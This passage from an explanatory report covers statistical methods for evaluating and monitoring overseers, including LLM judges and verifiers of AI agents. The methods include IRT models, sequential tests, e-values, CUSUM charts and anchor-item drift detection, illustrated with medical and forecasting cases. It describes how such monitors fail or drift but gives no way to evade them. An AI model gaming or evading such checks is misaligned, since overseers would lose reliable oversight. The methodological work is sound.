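- an effect for each combination of grader and question shows where graders systematically disagree;
- an effect for length shows whether graders prefer longer answers.

The developer fits the model with and without a given effect, checks which version predicts the scores better, and looks at the range of plausible values for the effect. The same analysis can both compare the AI systems and assess the grader. It also helps explain low agreement, which could come from random noise, a severe grader or favoritism, and each of these needs a different remedy.

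Dubois and colleagues illustrate the method with simulated data about an imaginary researcher who compares her own grades with an AI grader's. The simulations show how to use the method but don't measure how biased real graders are. The method can detect only the effects that someone thinks to include. If a grader rewards confident language and nobody has measured confidence, the analysis may wrongly attribute the higher scores to the systems that write that way.

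### When one skill number is not enough

Statistical models that estimate a single skill assume that one number can describe an overseer. Under the Rasch model, two judges with the same accuracy on the same cases have the same skill, so they should lose accuracy at the same rate as the cases get harder. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 AI models on grading students' answers to science questions. It found that models with similar overall performance often differed substantially in how sharply their accuracy fell as the answers got harder to grade. A developer choosing an overseer for hard cases should therefore look at accuracy on hard cases as well as estimated overall skill.

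This also limits the advice to test overseers on difficult cases. Some overseers may do well on hard cases but make careless mistakes on easy ones, especially when most of their work is easy. The Rasch model would underestimate how often they make these mistakes, because it predicts that a highly skilled overseer will get almost every easy case right.

Estimates of difficulty are also rough when there are few judges. In this study, each case's difficulty was estimated from only 17 verdicts. The standard error is about 0.5 if half the judges get a case right, and larger if nearly all do. If every judge gets it right, the best-fitting difficulty is infinitely low. Cong and colleagues therefore applied shrinkage to the estimates. They didn't use the two-parameter model because it would also have required estimating a discrimination for every case.

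Skill estimates are much less affected, because errors in the estimated difficulty of individual cases tend to average out. When the researchers split the answers in half, the judges' skill estimates from the two halves correlated at more than 0.99. When they split the judges instead, the difficulty estimates from the two groups correlated at only 0.79. So 17 judges and a large number of cases can be enough to rank the judges, but not to estimate precisely how hard a particular case is.

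A high difficulty can also mean that the label is wrong. On the hardest fifth of the answers in one dataset, the best of five featured models was right 16.6% of the time and the worst 2.1%, while random guessing among the five possible labels would have scored 20%. This shortfall is partly inevitable because the researchers identified the hardest answers by how many models got them wrong. But a label that nearly every judge disagrees with is worth rechecking before anyone uses it to adjust records.

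Cases that are hard for AI models may be easy for people. The same research group examined this in a later paper, *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026), using 1,600 summaries that both people and 17 AI models had rated for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. They fitted a many-facet statistical model to each group's ratings, then measured how far the ratings of each summary were from its predictions. Large differences suggest that a summary was hard to judge, though they can also mean that the statistical model fits badly.

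Human and AI estimates of the summaries' quality had a correlation of 0.37, but their estimates of how hard each rating was had a correlation of only 0.15. Between expert humans and the larger AI models, the rank correlation was 0.69 for quality but still only 0.09 for difficulty. The AI models had more trouble judging whether a summary was consistent with its source, while people had more trouble judging coherence. The models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and stronger judges might find different things hard. Still, these results are a good reason to check that human and AI difficulty estimates agree before using one to adjust the other's record.

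### Comparing overseers case by case

A simpler method compares each overseer with others who judged the same cases. If 95% of overseers get a case right, a correct judgment scores 0.05 and a wrong one scores −0.95. If only 40% get it right, a correct judgment scores 0.60 and a wrong one scores −0.40. The overseer's adjusted score is the average over all cases. If typical overseers find 88% of the bugs in the easy programs and 50% of those in the hard ones, the first bug-finder is 2 percentage points above average and the second is 20 above. Like the Rasch model, this method ranks the second higher, and it needs no special software.

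But the size of the lead is misleading. A perfect overseer could beat the average by only 12 points on the easy programs, but by 50 on the hard ones. Dividing each result by the standard deviation for that case reduces this problem.

A more serious fault appears when the comparison groups differ in skill. Suppose a company sends its hardest programs to its best reviewers, who find 75% of the bugs. An overseer who finds 70% of the bugs in those programs would look below average, even if most reviewers would find only 50%. An IRT model can correct for this if enough reviewers have worked on both the hard programs and the easier ones. A similar problem arises when hospitals compare surgeons whose patients are not equally sick, or when researchers compare forecasters who chose different questions.

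When every overseer judges every case, neither correction is needed to rank them. The Rasch model ranks overseers in the same order as the number of cases they got right. Likewise, in Sunkavalli's audit, ranking the judges' severity by their simple average scores gave exactly the same order as the many-facet model. The audit's 110,571 calls to AI models cost about $460, so giving every AI judge the same cases is often cheaper than correcting for different ones. Human overseers can rarely judge everything, but a developer can give them a shared set of moderately hard cases and assign the rest at random. IRT is most useful when the developer has done neither and the existing records still overlap.

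## Testing an overseer while the record grows

The sample sizes given so far are for a developer who fixes the number of cases in advance and looks at the results once. But checked verdicts usually arrive a few at a time, and a developer would like to stop as soon as the answer is clear. Deciding when to stop based on the results so far, known as *optional stopping*, can save many labels, but it requires a test designed for it.

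### Why repeated checks approve unfit overseers

Suppose an overseer is 80% accurate, which is too low for the job, and a developer's test would wrongly approve it 5% of the time. If the developer repeats the test after every batch of cases and approves the overseer the first time it passes, each batch gives it another chance to pass by luck. Klim McPherson described this problem in clinical trials in 1974. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) reports the main result, that testing ten times as the data accumulate raises the false-positive rate from 5% to nearly 20%. Researchers who plan ten tests can bring the overall rate back to 5% by using a significance threshold of 1.07% for each.

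Testing after every case is worse. *Retrospective cohort study of false alarm rates* (Poloniecki, Sismanidis and colleagues, 2004) analyzed 371 heart transplants at St George's Hospital in London, which had suspended its transplant program in 2000 because of concern about deaths. One test checked after each operation whether the death rate was significantly above 20%. If the true rate had been exactly 20%, this test would have given a false alarm at some point in 28% of such series, and a false alarm would be certain if the series never ended.

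In the real series, the test became significant at operation 19. After all 371 operations, the death rate was 21%, which was not significantly above 20%. The early alarm may still have been right, since 12 of the first 30 patients died, but the alarm was much weaker evidence than a 5% test normally provides.

### Wald's sequential test

With a *sequential test*, a developer can check the results after every case and stop once there is enough evidence. The best-known is the *sequential probability ratio test* (SPRT), which the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945. It compares two specific accuracy rates, such as 90% for a fit overseer and 80% for an unfit one.

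A right verdict has a probability of 0.9 if the overseer is fit and 0.8 if not, so it favors "fit" by a factor of 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. A wrong verdict has probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2, which gives a factor of 0.5. Multiplying the factors for all the verdicts so far gives the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the record is if the overseer is fit than if not. Because adding is easier than multiplying, the test uses a running total of the factors' logarithms. Each right verdict adds ln(1.125) = 0.118, and each wrong one subtracts 0.693.

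How high should the total be before the developer approves the overseer? Suppose approval requires a likelihood ratio of at least A. Every record that leads to approval is then at least A times as probable from a fit overseer as from an unfit one. Adding up the probabilities of all those records gives

P(approve if fit) ≥ A × P(approve if unfit).

A developer who wants to approve 95% of fit overseers and only 5% of unfit ones should therefore set A to 0.95/0.05, or 19. The same argument for rejection gives a ratio of 1/19. The logarithms are 2.94 and −2.94, so the rule after each case is:

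- approve the overseer if the total is 2.94 or more;
- reject the overseer if it is −2.94 or less;
- otherwise, check another verdict.

An overseer who gets the first 25 cases right passes immediately. One mistake cancels about six right verdicts, so an overseer with one mistake needs 31 right verdicts to pass. Five mistakes at the start lead to rejection.

The average length of the test is roughly the average final total divided by the average change per case. For a fit overseer, the total rises by an average of 0.9 × 0.118 − 0.1 × 0.693, or about 0.037 per case. It ends near 2.94 in 95% of tests and near −2.94 in the other 5%, for an average of 2.65. Dividing 2.65 by 0.037 gives about 72 cases. For an unfit overseer, the total falls by an average of 0.044 per case, so the test takes about 60 cases. The true averages for the SPRT are slightly higher, because the last verdict usually takes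 the total a little past the bound. A fixed-length test with the same error risks needs about 133 cases.

Lecture notes from the University of Oxford state that no other sequential test with error risks at least as low needs fewer cases on average. But this applies only when the true accuracy is one of the two values the developer chose. Wald's approximations also show what happens at other values:

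| True accuracy | Chance of approval | Average number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 60 |
| 82% | 13% | 78 |
| 85% | 43% | 105 |
| 87% | 71% | 102 |
| 90% | 95% | 72 |
| 95% | almost 100% | 38 |

The test takes longest when true accuracy is about 85.5%, because the effects of right and wrong verdicts on the total then cancel out on average. The average length is still below 133 cases, but about a quarter of these tests would run past 133 and about 7% past 250. A developer can set a maximum length and turn down any overseer who hasn't passed by then. This can't increase the risk of approving an unfit overseer, though it will exclude a few more fit ones.

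The table also shows that the 5% limit applies only to overseers with 80% accuracy or less. If 85% is also too low for the job, the "unfit" value should be 85%. Distinguishing 85% from 90% takes about 243 cases on average if the overseer is fit and 217 if not, more than three times as many as distinguishing 80% from 90%.

### Betting that an overseer is fit

The SPRT's error risks depend on following its stopping rule, which is hard in practice. The money for labels may run out, or a developer may want 50 more cases after a near miss. An *e-value* is a measure of evidence that allows for such changes of plan. By definition, its expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. The hypothesis here is that the overseer's accuracy is 80% or less.

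An e-value can be thought of as the running balance of someone who starts with $1 and bets against this hypothesis on every verdict. Each correct verdict multiplies the balance by 1.125, and each wrong one halves it. If the overseer's accuracy is exactly 80%, the bet is fair, because the expected factor is 0.8 × 1.125 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1. If accuracy is lower, the bettor loses on average. If it is 90%, the expected factor is 1.0625, and the balance tends to grow. In this example, the e-value equals the likelihood ratio from Wald's test.

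*Ville's inequality* states that if the hypothesis is true, the probability that the bettor ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. Suppose the bettor quits on reaching $20. A bettor who reached $20 more than 5% of the time would finish with more than $1 on average, but nobody can profit on average from bets that are fair or worse. The developer can therefore approve an overseer whenever the bettor reaches $20, and an unfit overseer will have at most a 5% chance of being approved. This limit holds however often the developer checks the results and whatever the reason for stopping the test.

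The factors of 1.125 and 0.5 are best for an overseer with 90% accuracy. If the overseer's accuracy were 84%, the money would shrink in the long run, even though the overseer is better than 80%. The bettor can avoid this by estimating accuracy from the earlier verdicts and using factors of p/0.8 for a right verdict and (1 − p)/0.2 for a wrong one, where p is the estimate. The bet is still fair at 80% accuracy for any p the bettor sets before seeing the next verdict.

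In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) use bets like these to look for an AI system's weak spots. They test the hypothesis that the system reaches a target accuracy on every kind of case that makes up at least 5% of the total. An auditor can choose each new case after seeing the earlier results, and the risk of wrongly concluding that the system misses the target stays below 5%. In simulations, an auditor who already knew the weak spot could expose it with 15 to 25 cases. Adjusting the bet to the results generally worked better than fixing it in advance.

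The same method could test an overseer who is accurate overall but poor on one subject. It doesn't estimate average accuracy, because the auditor deliberately looks for failures. Passing the audit may also mean little if the auditor is weak. In the simulations, auditors who followed a fixed plan often passed systems that had a weak spot.

E-values don't protect against false approval if a developer notices a lucky streak and then starts the bet at its beginning. Poloniecki and colleagues make the same point about surgery, where nobody can calculate the false-alarm rate of a test chosen after seeing the bad results. Testing many candidates also still raises the risk of approving an unfit one. If 20 unfit overseers each have a 5% chance of approval, there is a 64% chance that at least one gets through. Raising the target from $20 to $400 would bring the total risk back to 5%.

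### What the freedom to stop costs

A bettor using the factors 1.125 and 0.5 needs a little over 80 cases on average to reach $20 when the overseer is 90% accurate. But some fit overseers take much longer to approve. The fixed-length test would approve 95% of fit overseers after 133 cases, while the bet would have approved only about 85% of them by then. The bet needs about 200 cases to reach 95%.

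The disadvantage is greater for a developer who wants a range for the overseer's accuracy as well as a decision. A *confidence sequence* gives a range after each case, and in at least 95% of records, every one of those ranges contains the true accuracy. Each possible accuracy has its own imaginary bettor, who bets against that value. The range consists of the values whose bettors have never reached $20. It excludes the true accuracy only if the bettor against that value reaches $20, and Ville's inequality limits the chance of that to 5% over the whole record. *CELEUS* (2026) uses e-values to calculate such ranges for language models, while choosing which cases would be most informative to label.

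If an overseer gets 90 of 100 cases right, the Wilson interval is 83% to 94%. A simple confidence sequence, in which each bettor divides the dollar evenly among all possible true accuracies, gives a range of 77% to 97%. It would take about 320 cases to make this range as narrow as the Wilson interval. A developer who knows the number of cases in advance and will check the results only once is better off with the Wilson interval.

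### Stopping an AI agent before it fails

Sequential tests can also improve the judgments an overseer makes during a task. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that solve problems in several steps, such as searching for information and then answering a question. A *verifier*, which may be an LLM judge, scores the work after each step. A developer might stop the agent when the score falls below some limit, but this can stop an agent that would have succeeded, especially on a long task, because each step is another chance to get a bad score.

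E-valuator is a statistical wrapper that can be used with any verifier. It needs only the verifier's scores on some past tasks and labels showing whether the agent succeeded, and it has three steps:

1. Use half the past tasks to estimate how much more common each pattern of scores is when the agent fails than when it succeeds. This ratio is a bet against the hypothesis that the agent will succeed.
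2. In the other half, take the tasks that succeeded and find the highest ratio that each one reached.
3. Set the alarm threshold high enough that few successful tasks would ever cross it, with an allowance for the small sample.

The last two steps are needed because the ratio is only an estimate. If it were exact, Ville's inequality would supply the threshold. A version that relied on the inequality exceeded the permitted false-alarm rate on four of the six datasets.

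E-valuator guarantees a limit on its *false-alarm rate*, the share of successful tasks that it flags at any step. The developer chooses the maximum, and the rate stays below it on average if new tasks resemble past ones. With the researchers' settings, a 5% maximum requires at least 116 successful tasks in the second half of the data. With fewer, the method never raises an alarm.

Sadhuka and colleagues compared E-valuator with the verifier's uncorrected scores. These were the results on HotpotQA, a question-answering test, with a permitted false-alarm rate of 40%:

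| Method | Failures flagged | Successes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected scores | 84% | 60% |
| Uncorrected scores with a safe threshold | 36% | 12% |
| E-valuator | 78% | 31% |

E-valuator caught nearly as many failures as the uncorrected scores, with about half as many false alarms. It stayed within the permitted false-alarm rate on all six datasets. On MATH, a set of math problems, stopping flagged tasks early saved 16% of the computation, but the agent's accuracy fell from 57% to 49% because some of the stopped tasks would have succeeded. A false-alarm rate of 31% would be far too high for many uses. The verifiers were weak, and a better one would let E-valuator catch more failures at a lower false-alarm rate.

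Sadhuka and colleagues show that even a verifier with accurate probabilities can need this correction. In their example, 19,800 of 20,000 tasks have a 0.5% chance of success, the other 200 have a 50% chance, and the verifier reports these chances correctly. About 99 tasks in the first group and 100 in the second will succeed. A developer who flags every task with a chance below 1% would flag the whole first group, including about half of all the successes.

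### Monitoring after approval

An approved overseer can get worse, so a developer may want to keep checking some of its verdicts. Wald's test isn't suited to this because it stops once it reaches a decision. Continuing the running total doesn't work well either. After 1,000 verdicts at 90% accuracy, the total would be about 37. If accuracy then dropped to 80%, the total would take more than 800 further cases to return to zero.

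The *cumulative sum* chart, or CUSUM, solves this problem. It reverses the signs, so that each wrong verdict adds 0.693 and each right one subtracts 0.118, but the total can never fall below zero:

new total = max(0, old total + score for the latest verdict).

*Debate*, an article on monitoring surgeons, explains that this means a good past record can't hide a later decline. The chart signals when the total reaches a threshold. It has no lower bound at which it permanently accepts the overseer, so it runs until it signals, and it will eventually signal even if nothing has changed. Designers therefore choose the threshold based on how long the chart will run on average before a false alarm and how quickly it will detect a real decline.

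Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, applied this to a British heart surgery center where 6.6% of patients died within 30 days. Their threshold would produce a false alarm about once every 9,600 patients, or once in nine years. If the odds of death doubled, the chart would signal after 215 patients on average. A chart with the same false alarm rate, but based on the difference between observed and expected deaths, would take 485.

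An overseer whose error rate rose from about 7% to 12% would be similar. If the developer checked ten verdicts a week, checking 215 would take about five months. With a lower threshold, the developer would detect the decline sooner but get more false alarms.

Steiner and colleagues also adjusted for each patient's risk. If a patient's estimated risk of death is p and the chart is designed to detect a doubling of the odds, a death adds ln(2/(1 + p)) and a survival subtracts ln(1 + p). A death adds 0.67 if the patient's risk was 2.5%, but only 0.26 if it was 54%. Without this adjustment, the chart signaled that trainee surgeons were unusually good and that one experienced surgeon was unusually bad. Both signals disappeared after the adjustment, because the trainees had been given easier patients. An overseer's record could be adjusted for case difficulty in the same way, but the overseer shouldn't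 supply the difficulty estimates. Steiner and colleagues warn that surgeons who help estimate the risks could set them so high that their own results always look better than expected.

E-values can also monitor an overseer indefinitely, and unlike a CUSUM they limit the total risk of a false alarm. In Yitao Li's *Who Drifted* (2026), an AI judge repeatedly scored items from a fixed set that people had already rated, and one experiment compared ways of detecting a change in the judge. An ordinary 5% test on a moving window of recent scores, repeated after every new score, gave a false alarm in 75% of trials with chatbot answers and 67% with summaries. The e-value method gave a false alarm in 3% of trials with each. When the judge's model version did change, the e-value method detected it in 97% of trials with chatbot answers and 83% with summaries. A relative of the CUSUM, with its threshold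 set for a similar false-alarm risk, detected the same change in only 8% and 40%.

### When the charts would have caught Shipman

*Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) examined when a version of Wald's test could have raised an alarm in two British medical scandals. One involved infants who died after heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, and the other involved Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered at least 215 of his patients. The test weighs each death against the patient's expected risk. It could have raised an alarm about Bristol after the publication of the 1991 national register of heart surgery; the data studied ran to 1995. For Shipman, the alarm could have come in 1985 or in 1997, depending on the source of the data and the comparison group.

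The 12-year difference shows how much a monitoring system depends on its benchmark. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) describes the earlier date, 13 years before Shipman's arrest, as only theoretical, because nobody had data on individual doctors' death rates at the time. The researchers also chose their thresholds after the events, though they used values they considered reasonable.

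A monitoring system would also have had to watch innocent doctors. In a pilot study covering 1993 to 1999, CUSUM charts for 1,009 family doctors signaled for 12 of them, including Shipman. The other 11 had many patients who died in care homes, which probably explained their high death rates. At the same rate, about 300 innocent doctors would have needed investigation among the roughly 27,000 family doctors in England and Wales. According to evidence given to the Thirlwall Inquiry, a later British inquiry into deaths at a hospital, the signal alone would have shown only that Shipman was an outlier, not that he was a murderer. Spiegelhalter and Best recommend using such charts for screening, then carefully investigating the cause of any signal. A signal about an AI judge could also have an innocent explanation, such as a batch of unusually hard cases or a mistake in the labels.

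By contrast, most of the alarms were correct in a study of Massachusetts hospitals. Matheny, Normand and colleagues (2011), in *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system*, applied a risk-adjusted version of Wald's test to 23,020 heart bypass operations. They looked for a doubling of the odds of death, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing a real problem, and restarted the test each year. Among 83 yearly hospital records, the test flagged all five that the state had identified as having unusually high mortality. It also flagged one of the other 78, a false-alarm rate of about 1.3%.

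This result is encouraging, but four of the five correct alarms came from the same hospital, so the test identified only two problem hospitals. The state's analysis, which supplied the reference labels, used the same deaths and risk factors as the test. The study therefore shows mainly that the sequential test could reproduce the state's conclusions, potentially much sooner. The public had waited at least two years after the data were collected to learn of the first problem hospital. Matheny and colleagues warn that the test would probably be less accurate in live use, because the state's staff had carefully checked the records before the researchers analyzed them.

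## Whether skill lasts over time

Monitoring can catch an overseer's decline once it has begun, but a developer choosing an overseer also wants to know how much of a good record usually carries over to the next month or year. This can be measured by *persistence*, the correlation between a group of overseers' scores in one period and their scores in a later one. A persistence of 1 means the earlier scores predict the later ones exactly, and 0 means they don't help predict who will do well.

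### Fading skill and short records

Low persistence can mean that skill changed or that the records were too short to measure it well. In the earlier example, where true accuracy averages 85% with a standard deviation of 5 points, a record of 51 cases has a reliability of 0.5. If everyone in that group judges 51 cases in spring and another 51 in fall, persistence will be about 0.5 even if nobody's skill changes.

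Luck lowers the correlation by a known factor:

observed persistence = persistence of skill × √(reliability in period 1 × reliability in period 2).

Dividing the observed correlation between two periods by the square root of the product of their reliabilities gives the persistence of skill. With 51 cases per period, each period's reliability is 0.5, so an observed correlation of 0.5 becomes 0.5 / 0.5 = 1, which means skill persisted perfectly. With 204 cases per period, reliability is 0.8 and the same observed correlation becomes 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.63, which means skill changed.

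A developer can use the corrected figure to discount an old record. A judge in this group who got 48 of 50 cases right has an estimated accuracy of about 90% after shrinkage, five points above the group average. If the persistence of skill over a year is 0.7 and the spread of skill stays the same, the judge should keep about 70% of that lead, for an estimated accuracy of about 89% a year later.

The correction works only if the reliability figure comes from cases within one period, for example from comparing scores on odd- and even-numbered cases. If reliability is estimated by retesting people six months later, real changes in skill count as noise, and the correction hides them. Persistence also doesn't reflect changes that affect everyone equally, so it is still 1 if every overseer's accuracy falls by ten points.

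### The Good Judgment Project

Some of the best evidence that skill in human judgment can last comes from the Good Judgment Project, whose volunteers forecast world events in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Each season lasted about nine months and had over 100 questions. As Atanasov and Himmelstein describe, the project chose its "superforecasters" solely by their rank at the end of a season, taking the top 2%.

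About 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, and across all forecasters, the correlation between performance in one year and the next was 0.65. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* takes both figures from *Superforecasting*, a book co-written by Philip Tetlock, one of the project's leaders.

In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) analyzed 743 people who took part in both of the first two years and made at least 30 predictions. These people attempted an average of 121 of the 199 questions. Forecasters chose which questions to answer, so the researchers scored each person relative to others who answered the same ones.

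After 25 questions had closed, the researchers identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters. People had attempted an average of 15 of those questions. The two groups stayed more than half a standard deviation apart, on average, over the rest of the two years. Fifteen questions were therefore enough to separate the best forecasters from the worst, though ranking forecasters of similar skill would take many more.

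Mellers and colleagues also report a reliability of 0.88 for scores over both years, so luck contributes about 0.14 times as much variance as skill (0.12 / 0.88). A single year has about half as many questions, so luck would contribute about 0.27 times as much, and reliability would be 1 / 1.27, or 0.79. Dividing the correlation of 0.65 by 0.79 gives a little over 0.8 for the persistence of skill. This estimate is rough because the two figures may cover somewhat different groups of forecasters, and it is an upper estimate because a reliability calculated over two years counts some real change in skill as noise.

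### Better forecasters or better conditions

The project put the superforecasters it identified in elite teams, where they had skilled colleagues and a title to defend. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*, members of these teams were more likely than other forecasters to share relevant news and ask their teammates questions. Their later success could therefore reflect the new conditions as well as lasting skill.

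There is good reason to think the new conditions helped. If scores in consecutive years have a correlation of 0.65, forecasters far above average should typically keep about 65% of their lead the next year. But *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) found no such regression to the mean among superforecasters two years in a row, which selection alone would not explain.

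The 70% figure is also surprisingly high. If scores followed a bell curve with a correlation of 0.65 between years, only about 27% of the top 2% would finish in the top 2% again. Either the elite teams improved their members' forecasts, or superforecasters could keep their status without finishing in the top 2%. The researchers conclude that superforecasters were "partly discovered and partly created." They cite motivation and enriched environments as well as ability and learned skills.

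Elite teams can't explain all of the persistence. Mellers and colleagues left the elite forecasters out of their analysis of 743 people, and including them didn't change the results. Many of the remaining forecasters worked in ordinary teams, to which they had been randomly assigned, and some had received training in probability. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.30 with team membership and 0.17 with training. Squaring these correlations shows that teams account for about 9% of the variance in scores and training for about 3%, which leaves most of the lasting differences unexplained.

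Those differences may include effort as well as ability. A forecaster who reads the news every day will keep doing well for as long as the habit lasts. Similarly, if a developer promotes its best human evaluators of AI systems to a well-supported team and they continue to excel, that doesn't show how well they would do working alone again.

### How soon a record beats an ability test

A new overseer has no track record, so a developer might use an ability test instead. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) compared track records with ability tests in a later US government tournament. The first season, in 2018, had 188 questions. The analysis covered 326 volunteers who had made at least five forecasts, and they answered an average of 14 questions each. The second season, in 2019, had 398 questions and 547 paid online workers, who answered an average of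 55 each.

Forecasters also took tests of reasoning, thinking style and political knowledge. The researchers scored their accuracy in three ways:

- *simple scores* compared people's accuracy with that of others on the same question;
- *time-adjusted scores* also allowed for when people made their forecasts, because forecasting gets easier as the outcome approaches;
- *IRT scores* made both adjustments and gave more weight to questions that were better at separating skilled forecasters from unskilled ones.

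Scores from the first and second halves of a season had correlations of 0.36 to 0.40 in 2018 and 0.54 to 0.66 in 2019. The length of the records could explain the whole difference, without the 2018 volunteers' skill having faded faster. Their records were much shorter, with only about seven questions per half. If records of that length gave a correlation of 0.36 and skill didn't change, records four times as long would give about 0.69, which is not far above the 2019 figures.

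In a stricter test, the researchers used earlier questions to predict people's accuracy on questions at the end of the season. These were the correlations between predicted and actual accuracy:

| Basis of the prediction | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Past performance, simple scores | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Past performance, time-adjusted scores | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Past performance, IRT scores | 0.41 | 0.55 |
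| IRT scores and tests together | 0.39 | 0.54 |

Past performance here includes both how active and how accurate people were. In 2019, it clearly predicted better than the tests under every scoring method. In 2018, only the IRT version beat the tests by more than chance could easily explain. Adding the tests to the IRT scores didn't improve prediction in either season.

Once 20 questions had closed, past performance explained more of the differences in later accuracy than the tests did in both seasons. But in 2018 the most useful part of a short record was the number of forecasts a person had made, probably because people who often updated their forecasts tended to be more accurate. Past accuracy became the best predictor only after 40 questions had closed. By a measure that penalizes complicated models, adding past performance didn't clearly improve the model until 60 had closed.

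These numbers are small partly because the tests were poor predictors. Together with age, gender and education, they explained only 14% of the differences between forecasters in 2018 and 11% in 2019. In the Good Judgment Project, a test of abstract reasoning became less useful over time. Its correlation with accuracy fell from 0.22 on the first 50 questions to 0.10 on the last 50, which Mellers and colleagues suggest could be an effect of practice. A work-sample test, in which candidates judge real cases with known answers, might stay useful for longer, but it is effectively a short track record.

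Even weak information about skill improved combined forecasts. In 2018, giving more weight to people with better predicted skill reduced the crowd's average Brier score (on a 0-to-2 scale) from 0.271 to 0.238 with IRT scores and to 0.239 with the tests alone. In 2019, it fell from 0.339 to 0.324 with IRT scores and to 0.331 with the tests. A developer who plans to average many overseers' verdicts may therefore need less precise records than one who must pick a single overseer.

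### When past scores predict little

Not every group of forecasters shows this persistence. *Human judgement forecasting tournaments*, a study of public health practitioners in England during the COVID-19 pandemic, found minimal correlation between people's performance in two tournaments. Seventeen people took part in the first, and nine of them returned for the second. The typical score rose from 0.27 to 0.40, on a scale where a rational person with no information would score 0, but three of the nine did worse the second time.

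Nine people are too few to show that skill didn't last. If the true correlation were 0.65, as in the Good Judgment Project, a study with nine people could easily find anything from about 0 to 0.9. A developer with a small team of evaluators would likewise learn almost nothing about persistence from comparing their scores in two quarters.

Lie detection is a better contrast because the results depended on the material. In the retest study discussed earlier, students' scores were consistent from one week to the next for clips of children but not for clips of adults. It's more plausible that the adult clips never measured a stable difference between students than that the students lost one kind of skill within a week and kept the other.

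Persistence, the correlation between people's accuracy in one period and the next, can be low even when skill is stable, if people hardly differ in skill. Suppose everyone's true accuracy at some task is close to 55%, with a standard deviation of one point. Even if skill never changed, persistence would be about 0.04 with 100 cases per period and about 0.29 with 1,000. Forecasters vary much more, which makes the good ones easier to find. If overseers barely differ, a developer loses little by choosing the wrong one and gains little from keeping records on them.

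Feedback may also help skill last. Forecasters in the Good Judgment Project regularly saw their scores, whereas people who judge whether strangers are lying rarely find out if they were right. But everyone in the project got feedback, so the results can't show how well skill would have lasted without it. Evaluators who read AI outputs that nobody can check may also rarely learn whether they were right, so it would be risky to assume that their skill is as stable as a forecaster's.

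### How an AI judge can change overnight

An AI judge doesn't get tired or bored, and the same model with the same instructions should keep performing at about the same level on similar cases. But if its provider replaces the model or a developer edits the instructions, the old record describes a different judge. In the essay-scoring audit, one such update lowered the average grade by 133 points out of 1,000.

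Yitao Li examined two changes of this kind in a judge that scored about 1,500 chatbot answers from 0 to 1. One replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the other kept the original model but told it to grade more strictly:

| Criterion | New model: average change | New model: identical scores | Strict instructions: average change | Strict instructions: identical scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
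| Helpfulness | +0.06 | 64% | −0.15 | 45% |
| Correctness | −0.01 | 70% | −0.12 | 55% |
| Coherence | +0.02 | 83% | −0.09 | 63% |
| Complexity | +0.05 | 73% | −0.04 | 78% |
| Verbosity | +0.07 | 63% | +0.03 | 71% |

The average correctness score the new model gave hardly changed, but it scored 30% of the answers differently. A developer who watched only the average would probably have concluded that nothing had changed.

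### Telling a changed judge from a changed system

If a judge's scores for a chatbot suddenly fall, the chatbot may have got worse or the judge may have become stricter. A developer who guesses wrong might withdraw a good update to the chatbot, or dismiss a real decline as a quirk of the judge. Li's method distinguishes these cases with *anchor items*, a fixed set of outputs that people have already rated. It works as follows:

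1. Before monitoring begins, the judge scores all the anchor items, and the developer records the average gap between its scores and the human ratings on each criterion.
2. During monitoring, one statistical test looks for a fall in the judge's scores for the chatbot's new answers.
3. After every fifth new answer, the judge also scores an anchor item chosen at random. A second test looks for any change in the average gap.
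4. If only the first test raises an alarm, the developer waits for a set number of further answers to see whether the second one does too.
5. If the anchor test has raised an alarm by the end of that wait, the verdict is that the judge changed. If it hasn't, the verdict is that the chatbot changed.

The method relies on anchor items that never change. Updating the chatbot can't affect how the judge scores these old answers, so the gap should change only if the judge does.

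Li's anchor test uses e-values, and its bets work much like those on an overseer's accuracy. Suppose the judge's scores originally matched the human ratings on average. A bettor who suspects the judge has become harsher might gain 10% of their balance when the judge scores an item 0.2 below the human rating, and lose 10% when it scores one 0.2 above. If the judge hasn't changed, the balance stays the same on average. With five criteria and a bet in each direction, there are ten bettors. The test raises an alarm when any of them has turned $1 into $100, which limits the total risk of a false alarm to 10%.

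Li tested the method with 200 anchor items in simulated streams of 1,200 answers, with the change after the first 300. The hardest test was the strict instructions, because they lowered the judge's scores for new answers and so made the chatbot look worse. There were 120 trials for chatbot answers and 120 for summaries, and the judge changed in all of them. This is how often the method wrongly concluded that the system had changed instead:

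| Wait after the first alarm | Chatbot answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 50 answers | 29 of 120 | 5 of 120 |
| 150 answers | 18 of 120 | 1 of 120 |
| 300 answers | 10 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

The method did better on summaries because the strict instructions lowered those scores further, and a larger change is easier to detect. With chatbot answers, the anchor test typically took 370 answers to detect the change, which means about 74 scores on anchor items. The longer wait delayed the result but didn't reduce the method's ability to detect real declines in the chatbot.

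When only the chatbot got worse, the method correctly identified this in 41 of 60 trials, missed it in 17, and wrongly attributed the decline to the judge in 2. For summaries, it was right in 56 of 60 trials.

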